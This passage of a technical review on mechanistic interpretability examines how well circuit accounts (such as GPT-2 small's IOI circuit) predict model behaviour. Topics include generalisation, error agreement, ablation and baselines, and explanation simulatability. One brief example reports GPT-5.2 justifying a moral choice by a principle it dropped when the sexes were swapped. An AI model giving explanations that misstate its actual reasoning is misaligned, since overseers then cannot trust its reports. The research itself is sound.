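- **Unseen structure.** The sequence was new, but the nesting went no deeper than in training. The researchers tested short and long sentences separately, because the seen-structure sentences were all short and length might otherwise have explained a difference.
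- **Unseen depth.** The sentences came from a version of the language that allows 20 levels of nesting.

The seen-structure set is equivalent to putting new names into old templates. The models' accuracy was perfect on this set, nearly perfect on unseen structures and about 75% on unseen depths. They seemed to work much like an existing human-written algorithm for the task, in which the first layer computes the nesting depth at each position and the second uses that depth to attend to the last unmatched bracket.

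Friedman and colleagues then simplified how the second layer's head chooses where to attend, as a researcher might to make it easier to understand. One simplification, singular value decomposition, took the key and query vectors from 1,000 training sentences and kept only the few directions in which they varied most. Another grouped keys and queries into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster. A third, one-hot attention, gave all of the head's attention to the highest-scoring position and was not fitted to any data. Each simplification left a working model whose predictions the team could compare with the original's.

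The simplified model, reduced to four dimensions, made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on seen structures. On unseen structures, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model deviated from it considerably. Clustering led to the same kind of gap. Anyone who had tested the four-dimensional model only on seen structures would have thought it captured everything that mattered, and would then have predicted failures that the original doesn't have.

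This seems to be because the strongest directions carry coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, which is often enough for familiar sentences. When the original model made a mistake at moderate depths, it usually attended to a bracket two levels too high or too low, and an eight-dimensional version made the same kind of mistake. But the eight-dimensional version also did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. The eight-dimensional version could explain some of the model's errors within the range of the training data, but not those beyond it.

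One-hot attention failed in the opposite direction. It matched the original model on seen structures and on unseen ones, both short and long, but was slightly more accurate than the original on unseen depths. In deep sentences, the original sometimes gives the right bracket the most attention but still spreads too much over the others, and one-hot attention removes that spread. This improves bracket matching but makes the prediction of the model's behavior wrong, because it leaves out some of the model's errors. One-hot attention failed only the test on depth, so an explanation that predicts behavior under one change of structure may still fail under another.

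Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that fitting the simplification to more varied data might help in some cases, for instance if the clusters included deeper sentences. But a method that keeps the strongest directions will still drop a feature that accounts for little of the variation in the vectors, even if that feature matters a great deal for unfamiliar inputs. Anyone who uses deep sentences to fit the simplification also needs even deeper ones to test it.

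The team repeated the exercise on code, using four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java functions. They simplified one head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, counting only characters that the original model predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had not seen in training. Agreement was not discernibly lower on Java functions with deeper nesting, although depth had caused problems in the bracket language. This may be because the surrounding text in human-written code helps indicate which bracket comes next.

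The gap also varied by character, from small for whitespace and Java keywords to larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function. In the worst case, simplifying a single head cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the unseen languages. That head appeared to be an induction head, a type the IOI circuit also contains. IOI depends on repeated names too, so an account of it seems likely to look more accurate than it is when tested on familiar templates.

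Friedman and colleagues studied small models and simplified only one part at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce bigger gaps. A circuit account in words leaves out far more than their simplifications did.

### Does one task have one circuit?

In the bracket experiments, the trained model presumably kept using one method when the inputs changed. A language model might use different methods for different templates, and an account could then be right only about the templates it came from. The 2026 studies give conflicting impressions of how common this is, partly because they measure different things.

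*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* took 1,000 prompts for one task and found a separate circuit for each. It then measured the overlap of every two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. The paper concludes that researchers may never find a comprehensive circuit for a task, because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

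It also tested whether training a model with mostly zero weights would push it towards one circuit per task. It found no sign of this on a Python task about closing quotation marks, where the average overlap between templates was 0.21 to 0.34 in the sparse models and about 0.37 in ordinary ones.

Overlap figures need a baseline, because automated discovery can return different circuits for two samples of the same kind of prompt. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides one for prompts that ask a model to rate text. In one case, the circuit found after rewording the instruction shared 74.9% of its edges with the original, while circuits from two halves of the original data shared only 65–70%, so the rewording made no difference beyond sampling noise. But the rewording was a mild change, whereas the agreement templates differ in grammar. After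 "The senators like to watch television shows and", the next verb agrees with the first noun, but after "The teachers the parent" it agrees with the second.

Circuits can also share a head that does the same thing in response to different signals. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, which found that GPT-2 small's IOI circuits divide by name order, traced part of the difference to the signals that reach head 9.9, a Name Mover. When the subject comes first, as in "John and Mary went to the store", four heads mark "Mary" with a signal that an automatic procedure labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 attends to "Mary" because of it. When "Mary" comes first, that signal doesn't help, and the head relies on vaguer cues about parallel structure. The labels are only suggestive, since a language model wrote them, and 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small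 passed a test of whether the label fitted better than chance.

If the labels are right, a researcher who had used only prompts with the subject first might have written the account as "output the second name in the pair". They would have found the mistake by reversing the order of the names, but not by testing new names. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by wording instead of name order, so a statement of scope that is accurate for one model may not be accurate for another.

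Makou and colleagues object to inferring mechanisms from edges at all. In their main task, which tests copying, a model sees five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the first five words again, and must then produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control set, and found 75 circuits in five Pythia models. Two circuits from the same band overlapped hardly any more than two from different bands. The average overlap was 0.80 within bands and 0.76 between them in the smallest model, and 0.39 and 0.37 in the largest. Without the within-band figures, the differences between bands could easily pass for specialisation.

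They then ran each circuit on the other bands. In the largest model, circuits scored 88% on their own band and 86% on the others. Edges selected during discovery for only one band raised accuracy on the other bands by 81–97% as much as on their own. In every model but the smallest, edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

To check that their method could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that different parts did the two jobs. In those six, the overlap between circuits was 0.21 for different cues and 0.79 for the same cue. The edges specific to one job gave no benefit on the other.

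This is good evidence that different edges don't imply different mechanisms. It doesn't settle the question about templates, because using rare and common words in a fixed pattern tests only new words. The closest test to a change of structure used a version of the copying task without the ten distractors, on Pythia-160M.

| | Tested without distractors | Tested with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit found without distractors | 82.7% | 80.4% |
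| Circuit found with distractors | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| Full model | 88.4% | 98.7% |

Makou and colleagues report 96.7% transfer, the average of 80.4/82.7 and 88.9/92.4. Each ratio compares a single circuit's scores on the two tests. On prompts with distractors, the circuit found without them scores 12 points lower than the circuit found with them (80.4 against 92.4). This gap doesn't show up in the ratios because the weaker circuit scores low on both tests.

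Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) used the column comparison in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter, for instance by adding a third person to IOI. For 136 pairs of variants, they tested whether a circuit found on one variant did as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit, allowing for sampling noise.

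| | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |
| IOI, three models (21 pairs) | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small (7 pairs) | 0 | 6 | 1 |

Any shortfall larger than the noise counts as a failure, so some of the 86 failures may be mild. Others were severe. For example, one circuit that answered questions about which object was in which box had a faithfulness of 0.93 for the first object in the list but 0.27 for the eighth.

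Rai and colleagues found that overlap was a poor predictor of transfer, which supports the main point of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer. Edges are therefore a poor guide to whether two templates share a mechanism. Even so, circuits often fail when the structure changes.

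Some of these failures may come from the search for the circuit rather than from the model. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that a circuit found on a single question can fail to reproduce the model's performance on that question, even when a circuit found on a paraphrase succeeds. Before attributing a failure to the model, a researcher should therefore repeat the search on fresh samples and check how much the result changes.

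Pooling all the templates doesn't solve the problem either. Rai and colleagues ran circuit discovery in Llama-3.1-8B on an even mixture of addition problems and box questions. The circuit from addition alone had a faithfulness of −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit from boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition, so the model evidently uses different machinery for the two tasks. The circuit from the mixture contained parts of both and scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A pooled IOI circuit could score well in the same way, and an account that described it as a single mechanism would be wrong.

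### How widely an account may claim to hold

An account built on one template can also work on other inputs. Yao and colleagues found that 18 neurons and one attention head carry most of the subject-verb agreement signal in Pythia-1B. They had looked for the circuit only in sentences with subjects like "The key to the cabinet", but it also worked on sentences with relative clauses, sentences with nothing between subject and verb, and text from Wikipedia.

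That seems to contradict the near-zero overlap between agreement templates in GPT-2 small. But the two studies used different models and different ranges of sentences, and Yao and colleagues measured what the circuit does, while the GPT-2 small study compared edges. The GPT-2 small study also includes an example of transfer. Running the "teachers" prompt through the "senators" circuit turned a preference of 0.12 for the right verb form into one of 0.22 for the wrong form, but the "teachers" circuit kept most of the model's preference on the "senators" prompt, 0.26 out of 0.35. This was a single pair of prompts, picked as an illustration, but it shows that testing transfer in only one direction can be misleading.

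A claim about a circuit should therefore come with a list of the input changes under which it has held, and each step of a circuit account may need its own list. For example, the claim that the Name Movers copy the name they attend to could hold for both name orders in GPT-2 small, even if they attend to that name for a different reason in each order. A more detailed account of why they attend to it might need one version for each order. Adding detail makes an account more useful for predicting the effects of interventions but narrows the range of prompts on which it is likely to be true.

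The original evidence supports the IOI account for GPT-2 small on 15 templates with two people, where only the subject's name repeats. Researchers could extend this evidence by holding out whole families of templates in both name orders, then adding a third person or a longer gap, and reporting each result separately.

The number of templates also limits how much the test can show, however many prompts each one generates. If an account passes on all of ten new templates, and those templates are a random sample of the ways to phrase the task, the account could still fail on up to 26% of phrasings at the 95% confidence level, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. With 30 templates, the limit falls to about 10%. Hand-written templates are not a random sample, since people tend to write sentences like ones they have seen, so the true uncertainty is larger than either figure.

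## Scoring predicted answers, with the model's errors counted separately

The simplest way to score predictions about a model is to count how often they match its answers. For IOI, this count is almost uninformative, because on the original templates the published account and the rule "always answer IO" both match GPT-2 small about 99% of the time, and neither ever predicts an error.

### Agreement on correct prompts and on errors

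In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed scoring the prompts a model gets right separately from the ones it gets wrong. They treat each task as a choice from a fixed set of answers, which for IOI is just the two names, and count the answer with the highest logit as the model's choice. A circuit agrees with the model if it makes the same choice, even when that choice is wrong. They report three numbers:

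- Correct agreement, A_ok: the share of the model's correct prompts on which the circuit agrees with it.
- Error agreement, A_err: the share of the model's errors on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.
- The gap between them, A_ok − A_err.

If the model's error rate is e, the raw score combines the first two:

overall agreement = (1 − e) × A_ok + e × A_err

When e is small, A_err has little effect on the overall score. GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 IOI prompts, so a circuit that reproduced every error would score less than one percentage point higher than a circuit that reproduced none.

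The team ran each circuit on all 884 errors and 10,000 of the correct prompts, then weighted the results to represent the full set. With mean ablation, the manual circuit (the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found) matched the model's answer on 99.5% of correct prompts and 15.2% of errors, or about 98.8% of all prompts (0.99116 × 99.5% + 0.00884 × 15.2%). Always answering IO would match the model on 99.1%. The paper doesn't make this comparison, but it follows from its figures, as does the last column of the table.

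| With mean ablation | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Gap (points) | Overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer IO | 100% | 0% | 100 | 99.1% |
| Manual circuit, 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 84.3 | 98.8% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% | 85.5 | 96.5% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% | 57.4 | 98.6% |
| Edge Pruning, 256–268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% | 86.9 | 97.5% |

The manual circuit reproduces about 134 of the errors, but it disagrees with the model on about 500 prompts that the model gets right. With that many disagreements, it would have to reproduce 56% of the errors to match a rule that doesn't use the model at all. None of the four circuits in this table beats the constant answer. With optimal ablation, EAP-IG narrowly beats it, at about 99.3%.

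The gap can also mislead if it is reported alone. It is zero for the full model, which always matches its own answers, but also for a coin toss, which matches them half the time on both kinds of prompt.

### Which circuits miss the errors

The manual circuit's poor score on errors isn't surprising, since Wang and colleagues looked for heads that raise the logit of the right name. But the other three circuits came from automated methods that never used the right answer. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps each removal that changes the model's output by less than a set threshold. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to switch off. All three were designed to minimise the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. That objective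 favours keeping whatever causes the model's mistakes, yet with mean ablation the circuits reproduced at most 41.7% of those mistakes.

This may be partly because some circuits prefer the right name more strongly than the model does. On a scale where the model's average logit difference is 1, the Edge Pruning circuits scored 1.486 and the ACDC circuit scored 1.167. As with S2 Hacking, ablation seems to have removed something that works against the right answer.

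Zhang and colleagues also tested a task called Docstring, in which a four-layer transformer must name the next argument in the documentation of a Python function. The model chooses from 14 candidates and got 3,536 of 10,000 prompts wrong. A circuit reproduces one of these errors only if it picks the same wrong candidate. EAP-IG was an exception on this task because its circuit did not favour the model's correct answers. With mean ablation, it reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers, and with resample ablation it reproduced 66.3% of both. It still failed to reproduce about a third of each.

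Switching from mean to resample ablation cut the manual Docstring circuit's gap from 41.3 points to 8.2, but mostly by lowering its correct agreement from 77.1% to 47.2%. Its error agreement rose only from 35.8% to 38.9%.

The shortage of errors for the discovery methods to learn from seems to explain only part of the IOI results. The team also tested science questions and subtraction problems from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. On the harder set of science questions, Gemma-2 2B answered 38.4% of the prompts used to find its circuit incorrectly, yet the circuit that kept 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of correct answers and only 54.4% of wrong ones. In a follow-up on IOI, giving errors half of the total weight during ACDC's search raised error agreement from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered correct agreement from 98.7% to 91.0%. At IOI's error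 rate, the circuit stops matching the model on about 31 correct prompts for every additional error it reproduces.

Another possible explanation is that errors are close calls. If the model prefers "John" to "Mary" by only 0.2 logits, almost any disturbance could flip its choice, and ablating most of the model is a large one. To test this, the team paired errors with prompts that the model answered correctly by the same margin, to within 0.1 logits. They could pair 805 of the 884 IOI errors. On these pairs, the manual circuit reproduced 94.9% of the correct answers and 14.8% of the errors, so close calls explain very little of its gap. They explain more for EAP-IG, whose gap shrank from 57.4 points to 39.5. A positive gap remained for all twelve combinations of IOI circuit and ablation.

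On the harder science questions, by contrast, the model's errors were no harder to reproduce than other close calls. A circuit with 2% of the edges of Llama-3.1 8B agreed with 54.9% of the model's errors. It agreed with 80.0% of the model's correct answers overall, but with only 46.7% of the correct answers that were as close as the errors.

### Two computations that the account leaves out

If the manual circuit misses most of the errors, some other part of the model must be causing them. Zhang and colleagues searched for it by restoring heads that the circuit leaves out, each at a particular position in the prompt. They scored each addition by how many errors it recovered, with penalties for losing correct answers and for size. The search selected 63 of 3,574 candidate additions. The table gives results for the 26,000 prompts they had set aside, 225 of which the model gets wrong. The last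 column is again a calculation.

| With mean ablation | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer IO | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Manual circuit | 99.34% | 14.22% | 98.6% |
| Manual circuit, output shifted towards S | 98.93% | 20.44% | 98.3% |
| Manual circuit plus 63 selected additions | 98.93% | 75.11% | 98.7% |

With the additions, the explanation predicted 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers. Overall agreement therefore rose by only about 0.1 points and remained below that of the constant answer. The raw score barely shows the improvement in predicting errors.

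The third row is a control. Any change that makes a circuit choose S more often will reproduce some errors by chance, so the team added a fixed amount to the logit of S, set to lose as many correct answers as the additions did. That reproduced only 20.44% of errors. Random additions of matching structure reproduced between 17.33% and 41.33%, with a median of 29.33%. Restoring heads at random roughly doubled the manual circuit's error agreement, which is a good reason to run this control before crediting any particular set of heads. The additions may also lose more correct answers than it appears, since the drop was 0.85 points on a fresh sample of 5,200 prompts.

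The team then traced how the additions led to wrong answers and found two routes.

One of the model's errors starts with the object being given. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small ranks "Courtney" above the correct answer, "Sara". Some of the restored heads carry information about the object to the S-Inhibition heads and change how these read the repeated name. The Name Movers then attend more to the subject and copy it. When the team gave the manual circuit's Name Movers only this altered signal, the circuit made the same mistake as the model on 120 of the 137 prompts. Replacing what the restored heads had read from the object with what they would have read from "snack" brought back the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When the team repeated the swap but held the S-Inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared,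 so much of the object's influence passes through these heads, but not all of it. Nobody knows yet why "bone" has this effect.

The other route starts from the recipient's name. Five heads in the first layer change how that name is represented, which alters the keys that later heads use to find it. The Name Movers then attend to the name less, and the Negative Name Movers, which make it a less likely answer, attend to it more. Restoring only these keys reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while restoring keys at the other positions reproduced none. The account already includes two of the five heads, 0.1 and 0.10, as Duplicate Token heads, but only at S2.

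Neither route is part of the three steps, which give the object no role and treat the names as interchangeable. Adding a clause saying that some objects and names weaken the mechanism would not predict any more errors until someone could say which ones, although the account would still be readable and would sound more complete.

### Names and objects are not interchangeable

The 2024 blog post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, by ronakrm, tested the assumption about names by running GPT-2 small on every prompt that the original names, places, objects and subject-first templates can produce. S had the higher logit in 1.348% of the roughly 9 million prompts, or about 125,000. This figure therefore has no sampling error, but it does not cover prompts in which the recipient comes first.

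Many of the model's failures involved Lisa as the subject, whereas they would be spread evenly across names if names were interchangeable. When Katie was the recipient, the mean logit difference for Lisa was 0.018, compared with 1.817 across all other recipients. The standard deviation for Lisa and Katie was 1.19, so the model probably chose the wrong name in about half of those prompts. The means for Lisa with Alicia, Michelle, Samantha and Lindsay were also low, between 0.20 and 0.28. Even 1.817 is only about half of the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues reported across all names.

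The same check on larger models found far fewer failures, 0.044% for GPT-2 Medium and 0.064% for GPT-2 Large, with no obvious pattern by name, so the problem with Lisa may be a quirk of the small model. But the account is about the small model, and its three steps predict none of that model's errors, whereas a list of bad name pairs would predict some. Anyone who claims that an account predicts IOI errors should first check that it does better than such a list.

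Accuracy also varies by object, although how much depends on the scoring. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave GPT-2 small 300 IOI prompts and counted a success only if the first word it generated was the recipient's name. It succeeded on 79.7%. This is not comparable with the 99.1% above, because a model that continues with "the" or "her" fails this test even if it ranks the two names correctly. When the object was "the keys", the model failed on 42 of 45 prompts, compared with 19 of the other 255. Its failure rate on "the keys" was at least 75% in each of five versions of the prompt set. "The keys to the" is a common phrase in English, and the model may have been continuing it. If so, many of these failures are weak evidence about how it chooses between names.

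The pair then looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into thousands of features that people can often label. The feature most associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys", which suggested that the model was confusing house keys with encryption keys. Their checks didn't support this explanation. Removing the feature should have raised accuracy on the "keys" prompts, but accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. In four of the five versions of the prompt set, a different feature was most associated with failure. The features also didn't make failures easier to predict. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a simple classifier scored 0.927 using the 100 most relevant features and 0.929 using the model's raw internal state.

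### Baselines to report

A score for a circuit or an account means little without simple alternatives beside it. The results so far suggest four:

- A constant answer. For IOI it is always IO, and for other tasks it is the most common answer.
- An output bias, which adds a fixed amount to the logit of one answer. Researchers should fit it on separate data and match its cost in correct answers to that of the circuit it is competing with.
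- Random circuits of the same size and, ideally, the same structure.
- The model's own confidence. Matching correct prompts and errors by confidence shows whether a circuit misses errors in particular or close calls in general. An account that claims to identify the model's errors should also do so better than a list of its least confident answers.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests on science questions, a circuit in Qwen-2.5 0.5B reproduced 59.3% of the model's correct answers and 38.5% of its errors. After they fitted a fixed output bias for each answer letter, the figures rose to 70.3% and 62.8% on 169 held-out questions. Much of the disagreement between the circuit and the model apparently came from a preference for certain letters.

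Beating random circuits is often a weak test. Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for circuits that track whether a noun refers to something living. In four models, at the size where the discovered circuit first reached 85% faithfulness, random circuits scored 86 to 94 percentage points lower. Random edges rarely connect the input to the output in a useful way, so beating them rules out little besides luck. Researchers still have to measure this baseline, because it isn't always zero. In *Query Circuits*, random circuits had faithfulness scores of about 0.1 to 0.2 on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

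In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) made the comparison harder by building random circuits from complete paths through the model and increasing their size. The IOI circuit was still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This is strong evidence that the circuit contains something special, but not that the explanation of how it works is correct.

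The number of errors in the test set should be reported alongside these baselines. At IOI's error rate, a researcher needs about 11,000 prompts to collect 100 errors. With the 225 errors in the case study, an error agreement of 75.1% is uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the whole search for a circuit on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, and they recommend routinely reporting how much the results vary. One of their measures is circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the model disagree. This is one minus the raw agreement score. Like that score, it doesn't show whether the disagreements fall on prompts the model answers correctly or on its errors, so it should be reported separately for each.

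### Worst cases

Averages can also hide prompts on which a circuit fails badly. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) ranks prompts by the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's to find them. It uses resample ablation, so every score depends on both the prompt the circuit runs on and the prompt that supplies the replacement values.

When the two prompts shared the same place and object, the average divergence for the IOI circuit was 0.59, the 99th percentile was 2.49 and the maximum was 8.83. For a circuit that completes years ("The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17"), the maximum was only 0.60, so not every circuit has a bad worst case.

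They listed the ten worst matched pairs they found for IOI. In all ten, the model ranked the recipient's name above the subject's, while the circuit did the reverse, often with great confidence. Seven of the ten involved a kiss or a necklace, and they guessed that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. But their data contained only eight different objects, and two of the ten pairs involved a basketball. In three of the ten, the subject's name also appeared in the replacement prompt, which could have caused the mistake by itself. Still, the later finding that objects affect the choice of name through heads the circuit omits makes their guess more plausible than it was in 2024.

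When they let the place and object differ as well, the average KL divergence rose from 0.59 to 5.15. They argued that this was a fair test because nothing in the account depends on the place or object. However, KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, and in many of the worst cases the circuit's output was "them". The account was only meant to explain the choice between two names, so the increase overstates how wrong it is.

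The worst prompt in a sample can provide an upper bound on a percentile, even though worse prompts may exist. If 59 independent prompts are scored, the chance that all of them fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. The worst of the 59 is therefore an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. Bounding the 99th percentile in a similar way, while allowing a few prompts in the sample to be worse than the bound, takes about 1,000 prompts. These bounds do not extend to new templates.

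Shi and colleagues turned the idea of a perfect circuit into three strict tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts. In the independence test, the performance of what remains after removing the circuit should be unrelated to the model's. In the minimality test, every edge should matter more than an edge added at random. They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two of them, from tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from programs instead of training, passed all three. The IOI circuit failed all three, and removing about 20% of its edges reduced its faithfulness only slightly.

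These tests are demanding. A circuit could predict every choice the model makes and still fail the equivalence test because its logit differences are slightly lower than the model's. A failure therefore shows that the circuit is not an exact copy of the model, and Wang and colleagues never claimed that it was.

### How the ablation changes the score

All of these scores depend on how the researcher switches off the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-measured the IOI circuit's 87% score in several reasonable ways. Ablating single connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. When they also kept each head active only at its proper position, the median was well over 100%, although this version best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described. Scores were lower with resample ablation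 than with mean ablation, and lower when positions were ignored. Averaging over more replacement prompts raised the score.

The order of averaging and dividing also affected the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. On the real data, a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Even without those, scores varied so much from prompt to prompt that Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual prompts.

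They argue that there is often no correct choice of ablation, because the ablation partly defines the task. Mean ablation preserves the signal that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Zero ablation removes that signal, so the circuit also has to determine that a name is needed.

The choice of score can change which of two circuits looks better. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored circuits of equal size from four automated methods on faithfulness, measured by KL divergence, and on agreement with the model's answers to new prompts, including its mistakes. On four tasks in pretrained models, the circuit with better faithfulness had worse agreement in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, even though both scores used resample ablation. The rate was usually higher when the faithfulness score used zero or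 mean ablation.

They attribute the wrong rankings to ablation changing the signals around a circuit. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had ranked wrongly and restored some of the model's original signals outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, at least one restoration reversed the ranking, and the reversal held on new prompts. But they tried up to 50 restorations per pair and had no control showing how often the same search would reverse a correct ranking. They also tested each circuit on only 100 prompts per task. With resample ablation, the average loss from a wrong ranking was between one and two percentage points, or one or two prompts, so some of the wrong rankings may be noise.

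In the same study, the manual IOI circuit agreed with the model on 99.00% of answers when the team used resample ablation on single connections. In the September study, which resampled whole heads, the circuit's overall agreement works out to about 91%. The model usually makes about one error per 100 IOI prompts, so the 99.00% figure is little evidence that the circuit explains the model's mistakes.

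A written account can avoid the problem of ablation, since a person can apply its rules by hand and compare the result with the intact model's answer. The IOI account would then need a rule for predicting, before anyone runs the model, for which names and objects the model will choose S.

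## Letting a person or another model predict from the account

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps a person or another model predict the explained model's outputs. It measures the explanation and its reader together, because a paragraph or diagram can't be run as a program, and the predictions drawn from it depend partly on who reads it.

The idea is older than circuit research. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, credit the formal criterion to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) and the distinction between two kinds of test to Hase and Bansal (2020). In forward simulation, the predictor sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor sees an input, the model's output on it and an explanation, then predicts the output on a changed input. For IOI, the predictor might be told that GPT-2 small prefers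 "Mary" to "John" by 3.2 logits on a prompt, then asked what will happen if "Mary was tired" is added.

### Two phases and a gain

The usual protocol has two phases. In the first, the predictor sees the original input, the model's answer and the changed input, and predicts the new answer. In the second, the predictor gets the same material plus the explanation. The researcher runs the model on the changed input and scores both predictions:

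gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it

A predictor who is already right 95% of the time can gain at most five points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Going from 80% to 85% is a normalised gain of 25%. The measure becomes unstable when the starting score is close to 100%, as it would be on the original IOI templates.

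Mayne and colleagues tested the explanations that 18 language models gave for their own answers, using 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two attributes. The explanations raised the predictor models' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. But 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

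### What else can raise the score

An explanation can help a predictor by revealing the answer. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, a model's reasoning included the fact that a passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine. The follow-up question was when that office was founded. The predictor could then tell, without knowing anything about the model, that it would decline to answer.

The predictor may also know how to do the task and predict the model's answer by working out the correct one. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) show the extent to which this can happen in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They asked four language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers that sort biographies by profession and reviews by sentiment, among other tasks. Each test used 20 texts for learning and 20 for evaluation, and the classifier was wrong on half of the texts. The prompts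 ranged from only a task description and class names to versions with examples and three kinds of explanation: concepts the classifier seemed to use, the words that influenced it most, and written rationales.

A predictor that always gave the correct class would score 0.5 on such a set. Given only the class names, the predictors scored above 0.7 on several datasets, which requires matching more than 40% of the classifier's errors. Many of the same texts therefore apparently confused both the predictors and the classifiers. Explanations added little for three of the four predictors, while the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the reverse pattern.

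The quality of the explanations also seemed to matter little. For a classifier that had to tell dentists from physicians and surgeons, one method explained "dentist" with the words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against "dentist". Both methods scored 0.712. Telling the predictor explicitly to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

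To keep predictors from benefiting from knowing the task, Poché and colleagues renamed the classes "Class_1", "Class_2" and so on. A deliberately empty explanation that just named the predicted class then beat every real method, because it told the predictor that Class_1 meant "surgeon". These results don't prove that the predictors ignored the explanations. All the predictors also had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without extended reasoning. Explanations helped most on hard distinctions, such as telling anger from annoyance, where the predictor could not solve the task on its own.

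A third way to score well is to use general information that the explanation happens to contain. Hong and Roth compared several kinds of explanation on 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages, with GPT-5-mini predicting the answers of three smaller models.

| Explanation shown to the predictor | Gain in exact matches (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
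| The sentence that influenced the answer most | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's justification, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The single most influential word or phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Rewriting the evidence fluently did not make it more useful, so polishing a circuit account may not help either. Step-by-step reasoning did best, but mostly because it contained information about the passage. GPT-5-mini gained 24.0 points when it used Llama's reasoning to predict Llama, and an average of 18.2 points when it used the same reasoning to predict the other two models, so about three quarters of the gain was not specific to Llama.

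### People and models as predictors

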